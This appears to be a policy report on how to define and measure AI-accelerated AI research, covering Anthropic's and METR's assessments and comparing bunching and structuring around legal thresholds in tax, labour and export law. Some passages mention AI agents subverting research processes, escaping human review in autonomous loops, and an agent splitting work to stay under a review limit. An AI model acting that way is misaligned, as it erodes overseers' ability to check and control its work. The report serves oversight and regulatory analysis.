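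The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey that their answers were a main input for ruling ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five of the 16 still chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted only those five, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

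Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But METR (2026) pointed out in the original version of its review that one of the five had never given a direct answer. The accurate count was therefore fifteen below 50% and one unknown. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their answers, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Anthropic's verdict was probably right, but the survey was too crude to establish it.

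### From the model's ability to the company's speed

Anthropic expected this kind of judgement to become "substantially more ambiguous", and it has changed the question since:

| Version | What Anthropic has to judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Whether a model can replace an entry-level remote researcher, or has doubled the average pace of 2018 to 2024 | Opus 4.6 judged unable to replace the researcher |
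| February 2026 | Whether a model can fully automate research in AI or other key fields | Opus 4.6 judged unable to |
| July 2026 | Whether progress is, or will be, twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | "Not yet" in August, met in November |

The February revision extended the subject beyond AI to other fields where fast progress could be dangerous. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for those fields, saying it understood AI research best. METR thought the proxy was probably sound but wanted an argument for it. METR objected more seriously to resting the case on full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without the model reaching full automation.

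The consequences of losing confidence were also mild. If Anthropic became less sure that Opus 4.6 was below the line, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. Anthropic generally defends limited commitments by arguing that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on several developers.

The July version addresses METR's objection by measuring the speed of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) divides the July definition into two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Using the fastest sustained rate as the new baseline, instead of an average, makes the threshold harder to reach. Testing a single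 model can no longer establish whether the threshold has been reached, because a model does not have a rate of progress.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already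 have crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A week later, it wrote in the system card for its new model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic amended the prospectus again and announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the decision was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that the system card and the amended prospectus can both be true, because the system card is about a model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading.

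Cotra had concluded four days earlier, from METR's figures, that Anthropic was already past the line. Anthropic reached the same verdict as this critic, but it based its decision on expectations, while she based hers on the past year.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its own assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

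The published case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which might mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR settled on "around twice" and wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

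The chart of scores can be read in more than one way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump when the first Mythos model arrived and otherwise steady progress. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading hard to defend. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user fitted the same points quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The difference between a jump and a faster slope matters because a jump may never happen again.

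METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI, which a chart of scores cannot show. It did this partly by ruling out other causes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. METR thought human factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and Anthropic had interviewed the people behind the gains in the first Mythos model and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. But METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration still under way in October 2026. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess.

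If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.2. If AI accounts for half, the rate without it would be about 1.45. The July threshold requires only that the acceleration be plausibly due to AI, so either share would probably meet it. A law that required AI alone to have doubled the pace would not apply in either case.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, checks whether the numbers are consistent. Capabilities improve through more training computation and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have accelerated, methods must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally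 and only the work has sped up, it must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that researchers now need a speed-up of around ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

The match is striking, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a May survey by METR (2026), participants' median estimates were that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, and METR saw reasons to doubt even those figures. Controlled trials should be more reliable, because they compare the same kind of work with and without AI. In February, however, METR (2026) reported that its trial probably underestimated the benefit, because it was missing some of the developers who use AI most and the tasks on which developers expected AI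 to help most. As AI gets more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so evidence from trials will get weaker as regulators' need for it grows.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI's framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains progress at five times the 2024 speed, the line Segerie cited. In August 2025 OpenAI judged GPT-5 below "High". The automated research intern OpenAI announced in September 2026 seems much closer to the description of "High".

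Google DeepMind sets separate levels for speed and autonomy. A model reaches the acceleration level when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, for about the same total cost. As of October 2026, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon listed both levels as not reached. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one of them before the end of 2027.

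The same company could meet some of these thresholds and not others. If AI had doubled its rate of progress, it would meet Anthropic's threshold and perhaps Google DeepMind's, depending on what counts as "substantially", but it would fall far short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's "Critical" level. A company could also reach Google DeepMind's automation level without any acceleration, if its AI did everything its researchers do at the same speed and cost.

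### A common test for a break in the trend

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) want to replace this variety with a common minimum that outsiders can check. For hacking and biological weapons, they try to estimate the expected harm. Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so they propose tracking the rate of AI progress instead. They argue that a threshold on this rate would cover the wording all three companies use. Their test would measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and determine whether a new model breaks it.

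For example, suppose scores on an index have risen by 15 points a year, and individual models usually score within 4 points of the trend. An auditor might declare a break when a model scores more than 4 points above the trend. If progress speeds up to 29 points a year, which is about the recent pace on AECI, new models will pass that threshold after three and a half months. If it speeds up by only 30%, they will take almost eleven months. The test therefore detects the largest changes soonest, provided that companies submit internal models as well as released ones.

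The choice of baseline can change the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If an index rose by 10 points a year before those models and by 15 afterwards, a new rate of 29 is nearly three times the first rate but slightly less than twice the second. Anthropic's phrase "fastest sustained rate" makes the second rate the baseline. The acceleration also shows that a trend can break because people invented a better method, so the test cannot establish that AI caused the break.

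A law that applies when progress is "twice as fast" has to specify the measure of progress, which matters even more than the baseline. In November OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code and published their log-perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that this error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This does not show that OpenAI is accelerating more than Anthropic, because a fall in prediction error and a rise in test scores are different quantities. Two indexes of test scores can also differ, as when Anthropic's showed more acceleration than Epoch AI's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that this is because Anthropic's index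 contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the top end.

### Other things to count

A change in speed also comes late as evidence, because it appears only after AI has changed the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics, several of which could change earlier. Some cover how much of the work AI does, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what share of its research budget goes on equipment such as chips instead of salaries. Others cover control, including which decisions AI takes part in, what permissions AI agents have, how often they subvert the process, and how many of their errors reviewers missed.

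The metrics on control are meant to reveal what the paper calls an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight research needs and how much it gets. AI can narrow the gap by giving researchers more time for checking, or widen it by producing more work than anyone can check. No single metric is reliable. A company's headcount, for example, might fall because AI has replaced researchers or because a rival has hired them. But an innocent explanation would be hard to think of if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication only as industry totals.

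An average can hide the fully autonomous research that a regulator is looking for. Suppose two companies each have ten lines of research, and each line consists of six tasks, from choosing a question to reporting the result. At the first company, every task is at level 3 on Epoch AI's scale, so AI does large chunks and people make the decisions. At the second, half the tasks are at level 5, where AI works autonomously, and half are at level 1. Both companies average 3. If the second company's level 5 tasks make up five complete lines, AI is running half of the company's research with nobody involved, and each result can feed into the next experiment without a person seeing it.

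Reporting the share of tasks at each level would distinguish these two companies, but it would not reveal the loop. The second company could have three autonomous tasks and three human ones in every line of research. Half its tasks would still be at level 5, yet no project could finish without people. This is why Pistillo and colleagues want companies to identify any line of research that AI leads throughout. Anthropic's figure of 26% could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the company's projects from start to finish, or that it leads about a quarter of the tasks in each project but no whole project.

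In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer and colleagues made an earlier attempt to fix the conditions in advance. They recommended four minimum safeguards that would apply once AI agents significantly automated or significantly accelerated AI development. Anthropic's figures show why it helps to have both thresholds. METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026, although Claude led only about a quarter of the work in August and did none of the measured work with full autonomy, so a threshold on automation alone might have missed the change. The automation threshold is still needed because AI could run a laboratory by itself at an ordinary pace. The word "significantly" leaves open how much is enough, and the paper warns that benchmarks could overestimate or underestimate how far AI can automate the research.

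### Vagueness, missing data and the choice of judge

The main difficulty seems to be measuring progress rather than defining the threshold. The July threshold has a number and a baseline, and people in November were arguing about whether the true figure was above or below that number, not about what "twice" meant. Some vagueness remains in "overall progress" and "plausibly attributable", but a legislature could remove most of it by naming an index and a starting date.

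Missing data is a larger part of the problem. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research. It describes access to that evidence as dependent on patchy, voluntary disclosure. Laws could improve that access. Pistillo and colleagues note that a California state agency recommended in November that companies be required to report automation levels. But METR had more data than any other outsider and still could not rule out 1.3 or 3. Some of this uncertainty will remain however much companies disclose, because there are only a handful of models a year and several possible causes.

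Someone therefore has to decide what to do when the evidence straddles the line, and so far the company has done so. In August Anthropic had a central estimate just below two, thought the real figure could plausibly be higher, and told the public "not yet". In the February survey it had followed up only the answers that implied more risk. It could also have vetoed METR's review of that survey, though it did not, and it made heavy use of its right to redact METR's later assessment. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped from METR's assessment midway.

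Anthropic does not always seem to decide in its own favour. It gave METR access, and it announced in November that it had met the threshold when it could have waited for firmer evidence. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that its chief executive was publicly asking the industry to slow down while METR was working. But a company about to sell shares has several reasons to describe its progress one way or another, and those reasons can change from month to month.

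An outside judge would remove that conflict of interest but would also need a rule for doubtful cases. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, centred on 1.9, implies very roughly a 40% chance that progress on the index had at least doubled. Anthropic would have been below the line if the law required the regulator to show that doubling was more likely than not. With the same data and definition, it would have been well over the line if the law required the company to show that the chance of doubling was under 10%. None of the three companies' thresholds specifies how sure anyone has to be that it has been crossed.

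## How people and firms behave just below a threshold

A legal limit on AI research would give companies a reason to stay just under it. Economists call this behaviour bunching and have measured it in tax and employment law, where the records cover thousands or millions of cases.

Bunching just below a threshold can be a sign that a rule worked or that companies evaded it. A company that reports 9,900 hours of work by AI agents under a 10,000-hour limit may have scaled back its project or only lowered the number it reported, and its reports look the same in both cases.

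### How to measure bunching

Suppose a law requires an outside review of every research project in which AI agents run for more than 10,000 hours, and companies would rather give up 1,000 hours of agents' work than be reviewed. To estimate how many projects there would have been near 10,000 hours without the law, a researcher counts the projects in each band of hours and fits a smooth curve to the bands well away from 10,000.

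| Hours of agents' work | Projects expected from the curve | Projects observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 to 9,000 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 9,000 to 10,000 | 110 | 200 | +90 |
| 10,000 to 11,000 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 11,000 to 12,000 | 90 | 65 | −25 |
| 12,000 to 13,000 | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| 13,000 to 14,000 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

There are 90 more projects than expected just below the line and 90 fewer above it, so companies probably moved about 90 projects below the line. The counts don't show how they did it.

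The band just above the line shows what share of companies failed to respond to the rule. A company with a project of 10,500 hours would be better off cutting it to 10,000, so the band would be empty if every company responded. It still contains 40 of the expected 100 projects, perhaps because some managers had not heard of the rule or could not stop a project midway. If the same 40% failed to respond everywhere, the 90 projects that moved are only 60% of those that companies had reason to move, which makes the total 90/0.6, or 150.

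All this assumes that the counts would have been smooth without the law, which may be false at a number like 10,000, because people like round numbers. A researcher can check whether projects also pile up at round numbers with no legal significance. If lawmakers move the line, a better test is possible, because the pile should move too if the law caused it.

### Pakistani taxpayers

In the late 2000s, Pakistan taxed each taxpayer's whole income at a single rate, which jumped at the edge of each bracket. A self-employed person who earned one rupee more than 500,000 owed an extra 12,500 rupees. If the rate rose from 10% to 12.5% at that point, the person had to earn about 514,000 rupees to keep as much after tax as someone who earned 500,000. Nobody who understood the schedule and could easily adjust their income would choose to earn an amount in between.

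Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, developed the method above to study these jumps. Their data covered every personal tax return filed for 2006 to 2009, about four million. The version in Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* reports clear bunching below every threshold examined. Among self-employed people, the excess was 1.7 to 5.5 times the number expected in a narrow band of income. The most responsive people lowered their taxable income by around 10%.

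Most people did not respond, however. In the ranges where a lower income would have left people better off, 51–86% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners stayed where they were. Some seem to have misunderstood the tax. Around 15–30% of people in these ranges reported an amount of tax that did not match their stated income, compared with 5–10% of people just below a threshold. People also learned, since almost nobody stayed in one of these ranges for more than three years. Kleven and Waseem calculate that bunching among the self-employed would have been two to seven times as large if everyone had been able to respond.

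The study measures taxable income, which falls when people earn less or report less. Self-employed people bunched much more than wage earners, whose employers usually report their pay to the tax authority. That suggests evasion but doesn't prove it, because self-employed people can also choose their working hours more freely.

Another Pakistani threshold resembles a limit on the share of research that AI leads. Anyone who got at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed tax rates on all their income. For people near this line, the difference averaged 6 percentage points of income, and many of them reported a share just under 50%. They could have done this by taking on more paid employment or by relabelling what they already earned, but the data don't show which. There was also a cluster at exactly 50%, where the higher rates already applied. Some of these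 people may have thought that the higher rates started only above 50%.

Waseem's essays also include a study of companies that comes closer to separating real changes from false reports. Companies on the standard rate owed 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was greater. The two amounts are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover. A company with a turnover of 100 million rupees and a profit of 5 million owed 1.75 million. Inventing 3.57 million in costs would have cut its tax to 0.5 million, but inventing more would have saved nothing further.

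Companies' reported profits clustered sharply at 1.43% of turnover. The cluster disappeared in 2008, when the government dropped the turnover tax, and reappeared at 2.86% in 2010, when the tax returned at 1%. The tax therefore caused the cluster. The study attributes most of the clustering to false reporting, because crossing the line barely changed a company's incentive to do more business but completely changed its incentive to invent costs.

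### French firms with 49 employees

French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, share profits with their staff and have an auditor certify their accounts. In their tax returns, far more firms declare 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) argue in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* that many firms stay small to avoid these duties. They fitted an economic model to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. In a 2013 version, they estimated that the economy loses less than 1% of GDP if wages can adjust, but more than 5% if wages cannot fall.

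Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, compared the tax returns with payroll records. When they recalculated each firm's size from the payroll, using the tax form's definition, the spike at 49 disappeared. The number of firms with 49 employees on the payroll was about what one would expect from the number of firms with 45 or 55.

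Firms often misreport their number of employees by accident. But the share that declared too few rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms were suddenly more likely to leave out one employee when they had 50, two when they had 51 and three when they had 52, a pattern that honest mistakes are unlikely to produce.

The firms risked very little. The employee count on the tax form does not affect a company's tax, so inspectors have no reason to check it. But it is usually the only public figure on a firm's size, and a trade union looking for firms without a works council has to rely on it. The law uses a different figure, based on how many months a firm has spent above 50 full-time equivalents over three years, which few employees could calculate. In practice, the duties depended on the declared number. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% when firms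 declared 50 employees, but hardly changed when they actually reached 50.

The French case is therefore mostly one of evasion. Firms that under-reported their staff later grew no more slowly than firms of similar size that reported accurately. This is weaker evidence than the payroll records, because the two groups already differed in other ways. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) add in a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, that the rules may cost less than some earlier studies found, because those studies assume that firms obey them.

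The threshold seems to have done less damage to growth than its critics thought, which is good news for someone who wants to limit AI research. The bad news is that many firms that should have had a works council did not get one.

### Chips designed to fall below an export limit

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits. One was on total performance, a score for how much calculation a chip can do per second, and the other on how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip that stayed under either limit was exempt.

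Nvidia kept its chips' performance but reduced the speed at which they exchange data. Clarke reported in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* that the A800 appeared to be essentially an A100 with slower connections to other chips. Computers containing the A800 were on sale in China by 9 November, about a month after the rule came out, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* (2022). Nvidia made the H800 in the same way from its more powerful H100. Nvidia openly designed these chips to meet the rule, so the bunching can be detected without statistics.

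This was legal, as CSET notes, and Nvidia did not misreport anything, since the connections really were slower. Slower connections matter because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly while training a large model. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* concludes that the 2022 limits restricted supercomputers and other large installations but not the performance of each chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, decided this was not enough because such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek later confirmed the concern by training its V3 model on H800s.

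The chips therefore fall between compliance and evasion. In France, firms changed only the number they declared. Nvidia changed the product itself, but it lost much less of its usefulness for AI than lawmakers had intended. Better auditing would not have helped, because the problem was the choice of proxy.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on data speed and added one on performance density, which is a chip's performance divided by its area. It also introduced a middle category. CSET gives the new limits for data-centre chips sold to China:

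| Total performance and density | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Performance of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 | Full licence, usually refused |
| Performance of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Advance notice and an expedited decision |
| Anything lower | None |

The A800 and H800 now needed a full licence. But a chip with a performance of 2,399 and a density of 3.1 needed none, so designers had new limits to stay under. Nvidia later made another chip for China, the H20. *The October 2023 Reload*, from The Fab visualizations, includes the H20 in its account of the new rule.

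An official limit can also rise to fit a product that already exists. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, for chips with a performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The old figure was 4,800. The bureau gave Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip that could qualify.

Chinese chip purchases do not depend on the export limit alone. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026 but had stopped shipping them by November, even though the US government still allowed it (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). A researcher who judged the export rule only by the number of chips sold could easily attribute a drop to the rule when it had another cause.

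Chinese companies can also rent time on restricted chips in other countries instead of importing them. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with computing power above a total performance of 12 million, equivalent to 2,500 chips with a score of 4,800 each. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

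The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres. On the day it took effect, the law firm Morrison Foerster suggested to clients, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), that operators with several sites assess whether the rule would count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that follows this advice may be complying as BIS intended, or may be preparing to supply just under the 12 million threshold from each of several separate sites.

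### What this implies for AI research

AI companies would probably respond faster than Pakistani taxpayers did. Many of those taxpayers misread the schedule or could not change their income in time, and they stood to gain at most a few per cent of their income. The ten or so leading AI companies all have lawyers, and a limit on research could cost them billions of dollars. They are more likely to act like Nvidia, which had a new chip on the market within about a month.

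A company could get round a 10,000-hour limit by recording research as product testing, which resembles the French firms' false declarations. It could also switch to agents that do more in each hour, which resembles the H800 case because the company's figures would be accurate.

Askenazy and colleagues could expose the false declarations because firms had to keep a second record for another purpose and would have been fined for falsifying it. AI companies or their suppliers similarly keep records of chips, electricity and cloud services, which an auditor could compare with the hours or operations of computing that a company declares. There is no second record of how much of the research AI leads, so an auditor checking Anthropic's figure of 26% would have to grade the work again.

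Regulators would also find it hard to detect bunching from the number of AI models near a threshold. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that a smooth curve predicts 12 models just below that line in a year, and 17 appear. An excess at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten, even if every developer had ignored the line. If the curve predicted 12,000 and 17,000 appeared, chance could not plausibly explain the difference. A regulator would therefore have to examine individual AI models and ask why their developers stopped where they did.

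Even when a developer really does cut back to stay just below a line, the cut may achieve little. Under a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a developer that planned a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ could cut it by 10%, to 0.99 × 10²⁵. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as in an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods would make up for that cut in about five weeks. The limit would restrain a developer much more if it had planned a run of 10²⁶ operations, because making up for a tenfold cut would take about two years. Bunching studies are least informative about developers that planned runs far above the line, because the studies measure only what happens close to it.

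## Whether rules against splitting and near-misses work

For more than a century, courts have distinguished companies that stop just short of a legal limit from companies that only pretend to, and legislators have written rules against splitting a large transaction into small ones.

### How close to a line a company may go

Justice Holmes, who defended arbitrary lines in the Kentucky mortgage case, also believed that people may go right up to them. He wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916). A Wisconsin man had put stocks and bonds in a trust in another state but kept the income for life and the power to decide who would get the fund. The Court held that a person who stays on the safe side of the line commits no offence by using everything the law permits. It still let Wisconsin tax the whole fund as an inheritance, because the man had not really given it away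 before he died.

The taxpayer in *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex rel. Knox* (1930) lost too. An oil company sold gasoline to shrimp packers at their wharves in Biloxi, and the packers took it on their own boats to fishermen in Louisiana. Mississippi could not tax interstate commerce, so the company had each boat's master sign a document under which the gasoline remained the company's property until it reached Louisiana. Holmes did not object that the company's only purpose was to avoid the tax. He wrote that the very meaning of a legal line is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. But the packers already had the gasoline and could do as they liked with it, so the document did not protect the sales from the tax.

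On Holmes's view, a laboratory facing a limit of 10,000 hours of work by AI agents may plan to use 9,900. But it would still exceed the limit if it ran a single 40,000-hour project under five names.

The Court sounded less tolerant in *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952). A trucking company had sent carbon bisulphide, which catches fire easily, through the Holland Tunnel three times. A regulation required drivers with such loads to avoid tunnels and crowded places "so far as practicable", and the company argued that this was too vague to enforce. The Court rejected that argument, by six votes to three according to Ballotpedia's *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States (1952)*. It held that someone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a safer, practicable route existed, and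 that the company knew of it or wilfully failed to ask.

Holmes's attitude suits a bright line, while the one in Boyce suits a standard. Suppose a law required a laboratory to keep "enough" people who understand its research, and a court might set the minimum anywhere between 20 and 40. A cautious laboratory would keep 40. That margin makes it harder to gradually approach the legal minimum, but the laboratory pays for up to 20 people the law may not require.

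### Making the split a crime

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Drug dealers avoided the reports by splitting their cash into smaller transactions, which appeals courts in several parts of the country did not consider a crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033. Structuring* describes how Congress responded in 1986 by making it one. Under section 5324 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, breaking up a transaction to evade the report, known as structuring, now carries up to five years in prison, even if the money is legal.

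The best-known defendant, Waldemar Ratzlaf, lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988 and had a week to pay. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), he returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. It would accept a cashier's check without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks. He paid off $76,000 of the debt this way.

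The judge told the jury that prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to evade it, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four. The penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully", and the majority took this to require proof that Ratzlaf also knew structuring was illegal.

The majority reasoned that people often split deposits or payments innocently. A shopkeeper might take $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she fears a tax audit, or because she thinks a report would attract burglars. In the 1860s, when checks of $20 or more carried a two-cent tax, the law let people pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks. Justice Blackmun replied for the dissenters that anyone guilty of structuring already knows that the government regulates large cash transactions, and so can hardly complain that they had no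 warning.

After the decision, the Department of Justice had to drop many pending prosecutions because investigators had not looked for evidence that the defendants knew structuring was a crime. People already convicted asked the courts to reopen their cases. Within nine months Congress had removed the word "willfully" for this offence, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant's purpose was to evade the report.

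It is harder to find out how well the law works. TRAC's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a page of federal court statistics, listed four convictions for part of fiscal year 2026. The number may be low because the law deters people, because prosecutors seldom use it, or because they charge the same people with more serious crimes. There is better evidence of the law's harms. In 2017 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring investigations and found that in about nine out of ten the money came from legal sources. Many of the owners ran small businesses. Congress has since restricted the tax authority's seizures in structuring cases.

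A law against splitting AI research could require proof of the same purpose, but prosecutors would find that purpose harder to prove. A person doesn't need several banks to pay one debt, but a laboratory nearly always has a scientific reason to end one project and start another. Prosecutors would therefore need messages or plans that mention the limit, and company lawyers would soon teach staff not to write them.

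If a manager told an AI agent to finish some research quickly and keep every project under 10,000 hours, the agent might divide the work without any person having decided to evade the law. Legislators could cover every split that avoids review, whatever its purpose, but they would then also catch companies that divided their work for good reasons.

### Adding the pieces together

Legislators can sometimes avoid the question of purpose by counting several steps as one. American merger law does this using only the dates and prices of purchases. Companies must notify the government before a purchase above a certain value, then wait while officials examine it. A buyer that acquires a company's shares in ten small lots must count the shares it already holds, so even a tiny tenth lot can trigger the duty to notify. The rules also generally add together purchases of assets from the same seller within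 180 days.

A broader rule, section 801.90 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, backs up this arithmetic. Officials disregard any device a company uses to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. They applied this rule to Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business in 2016. Canon paid about $6.1 billion up front, but a company created for the deal held the voting shares until the competition authorities had cleared it. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay a total of $5 million to settle the American case. The rule let officials act against an elaborate scheme, but the penalty was less than 0.1% of the price.

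American tax courts have a similar step-transaction doctrine, which lets them treat formally separate steps as a single transaction. They use three tests. The strictest requires that the taxpayer was bound to take the later steps when taking the first. Another requires that the taxpayer intended from the start to reach the final result. The third requires that the steps depended on each other so closely that one would have been pointless without the rest.

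The company that split its 40,000 hours of research into five projects passes the strictest test, because it was never bound to run the second project. It probably passes the third as well, because each project produced a better model that it could have sold. It might fail the test of intention, but a company that decided on each project as it went along would pass that too. The doctrine works against steps that make no sense alone, and salami-slicing in AI research is difficult to stop partly because every slice is useful.

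Adding up hours mechanically, as merger officials add up shares, would catch all five projects whatever the company intended.

### The British rule against abuse

Some countries also have a general rule against avoidance, which covers schemes that no legislator foresaw. The United Kingdom adopted one for tax in the Finance Act 2013. The tax authority must show that a main purpose of an arrangement was to gain a tax advantage. It must also show that the arrangement was abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax rules. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test.

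The second "reasonable" protects the taxpayer, because a judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must still allow it if a reasonable person could think otherwise. The judge considers, among other things, whether the scheme involved contrived steps and whether its results fit the policy behind the tax rules. Before acting, the tax authority must also ask an independent panel for its opinion, which the courts must take into account.

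The panel gave its first opinion in 2017, four years after the rule came in, on a scheme that used gold bullion to reward a company's directors. It found the scheme unreasonable. The small number of cases doesn't show whether the rule has deterred people from selling such schemes or is too narrow to matter much.

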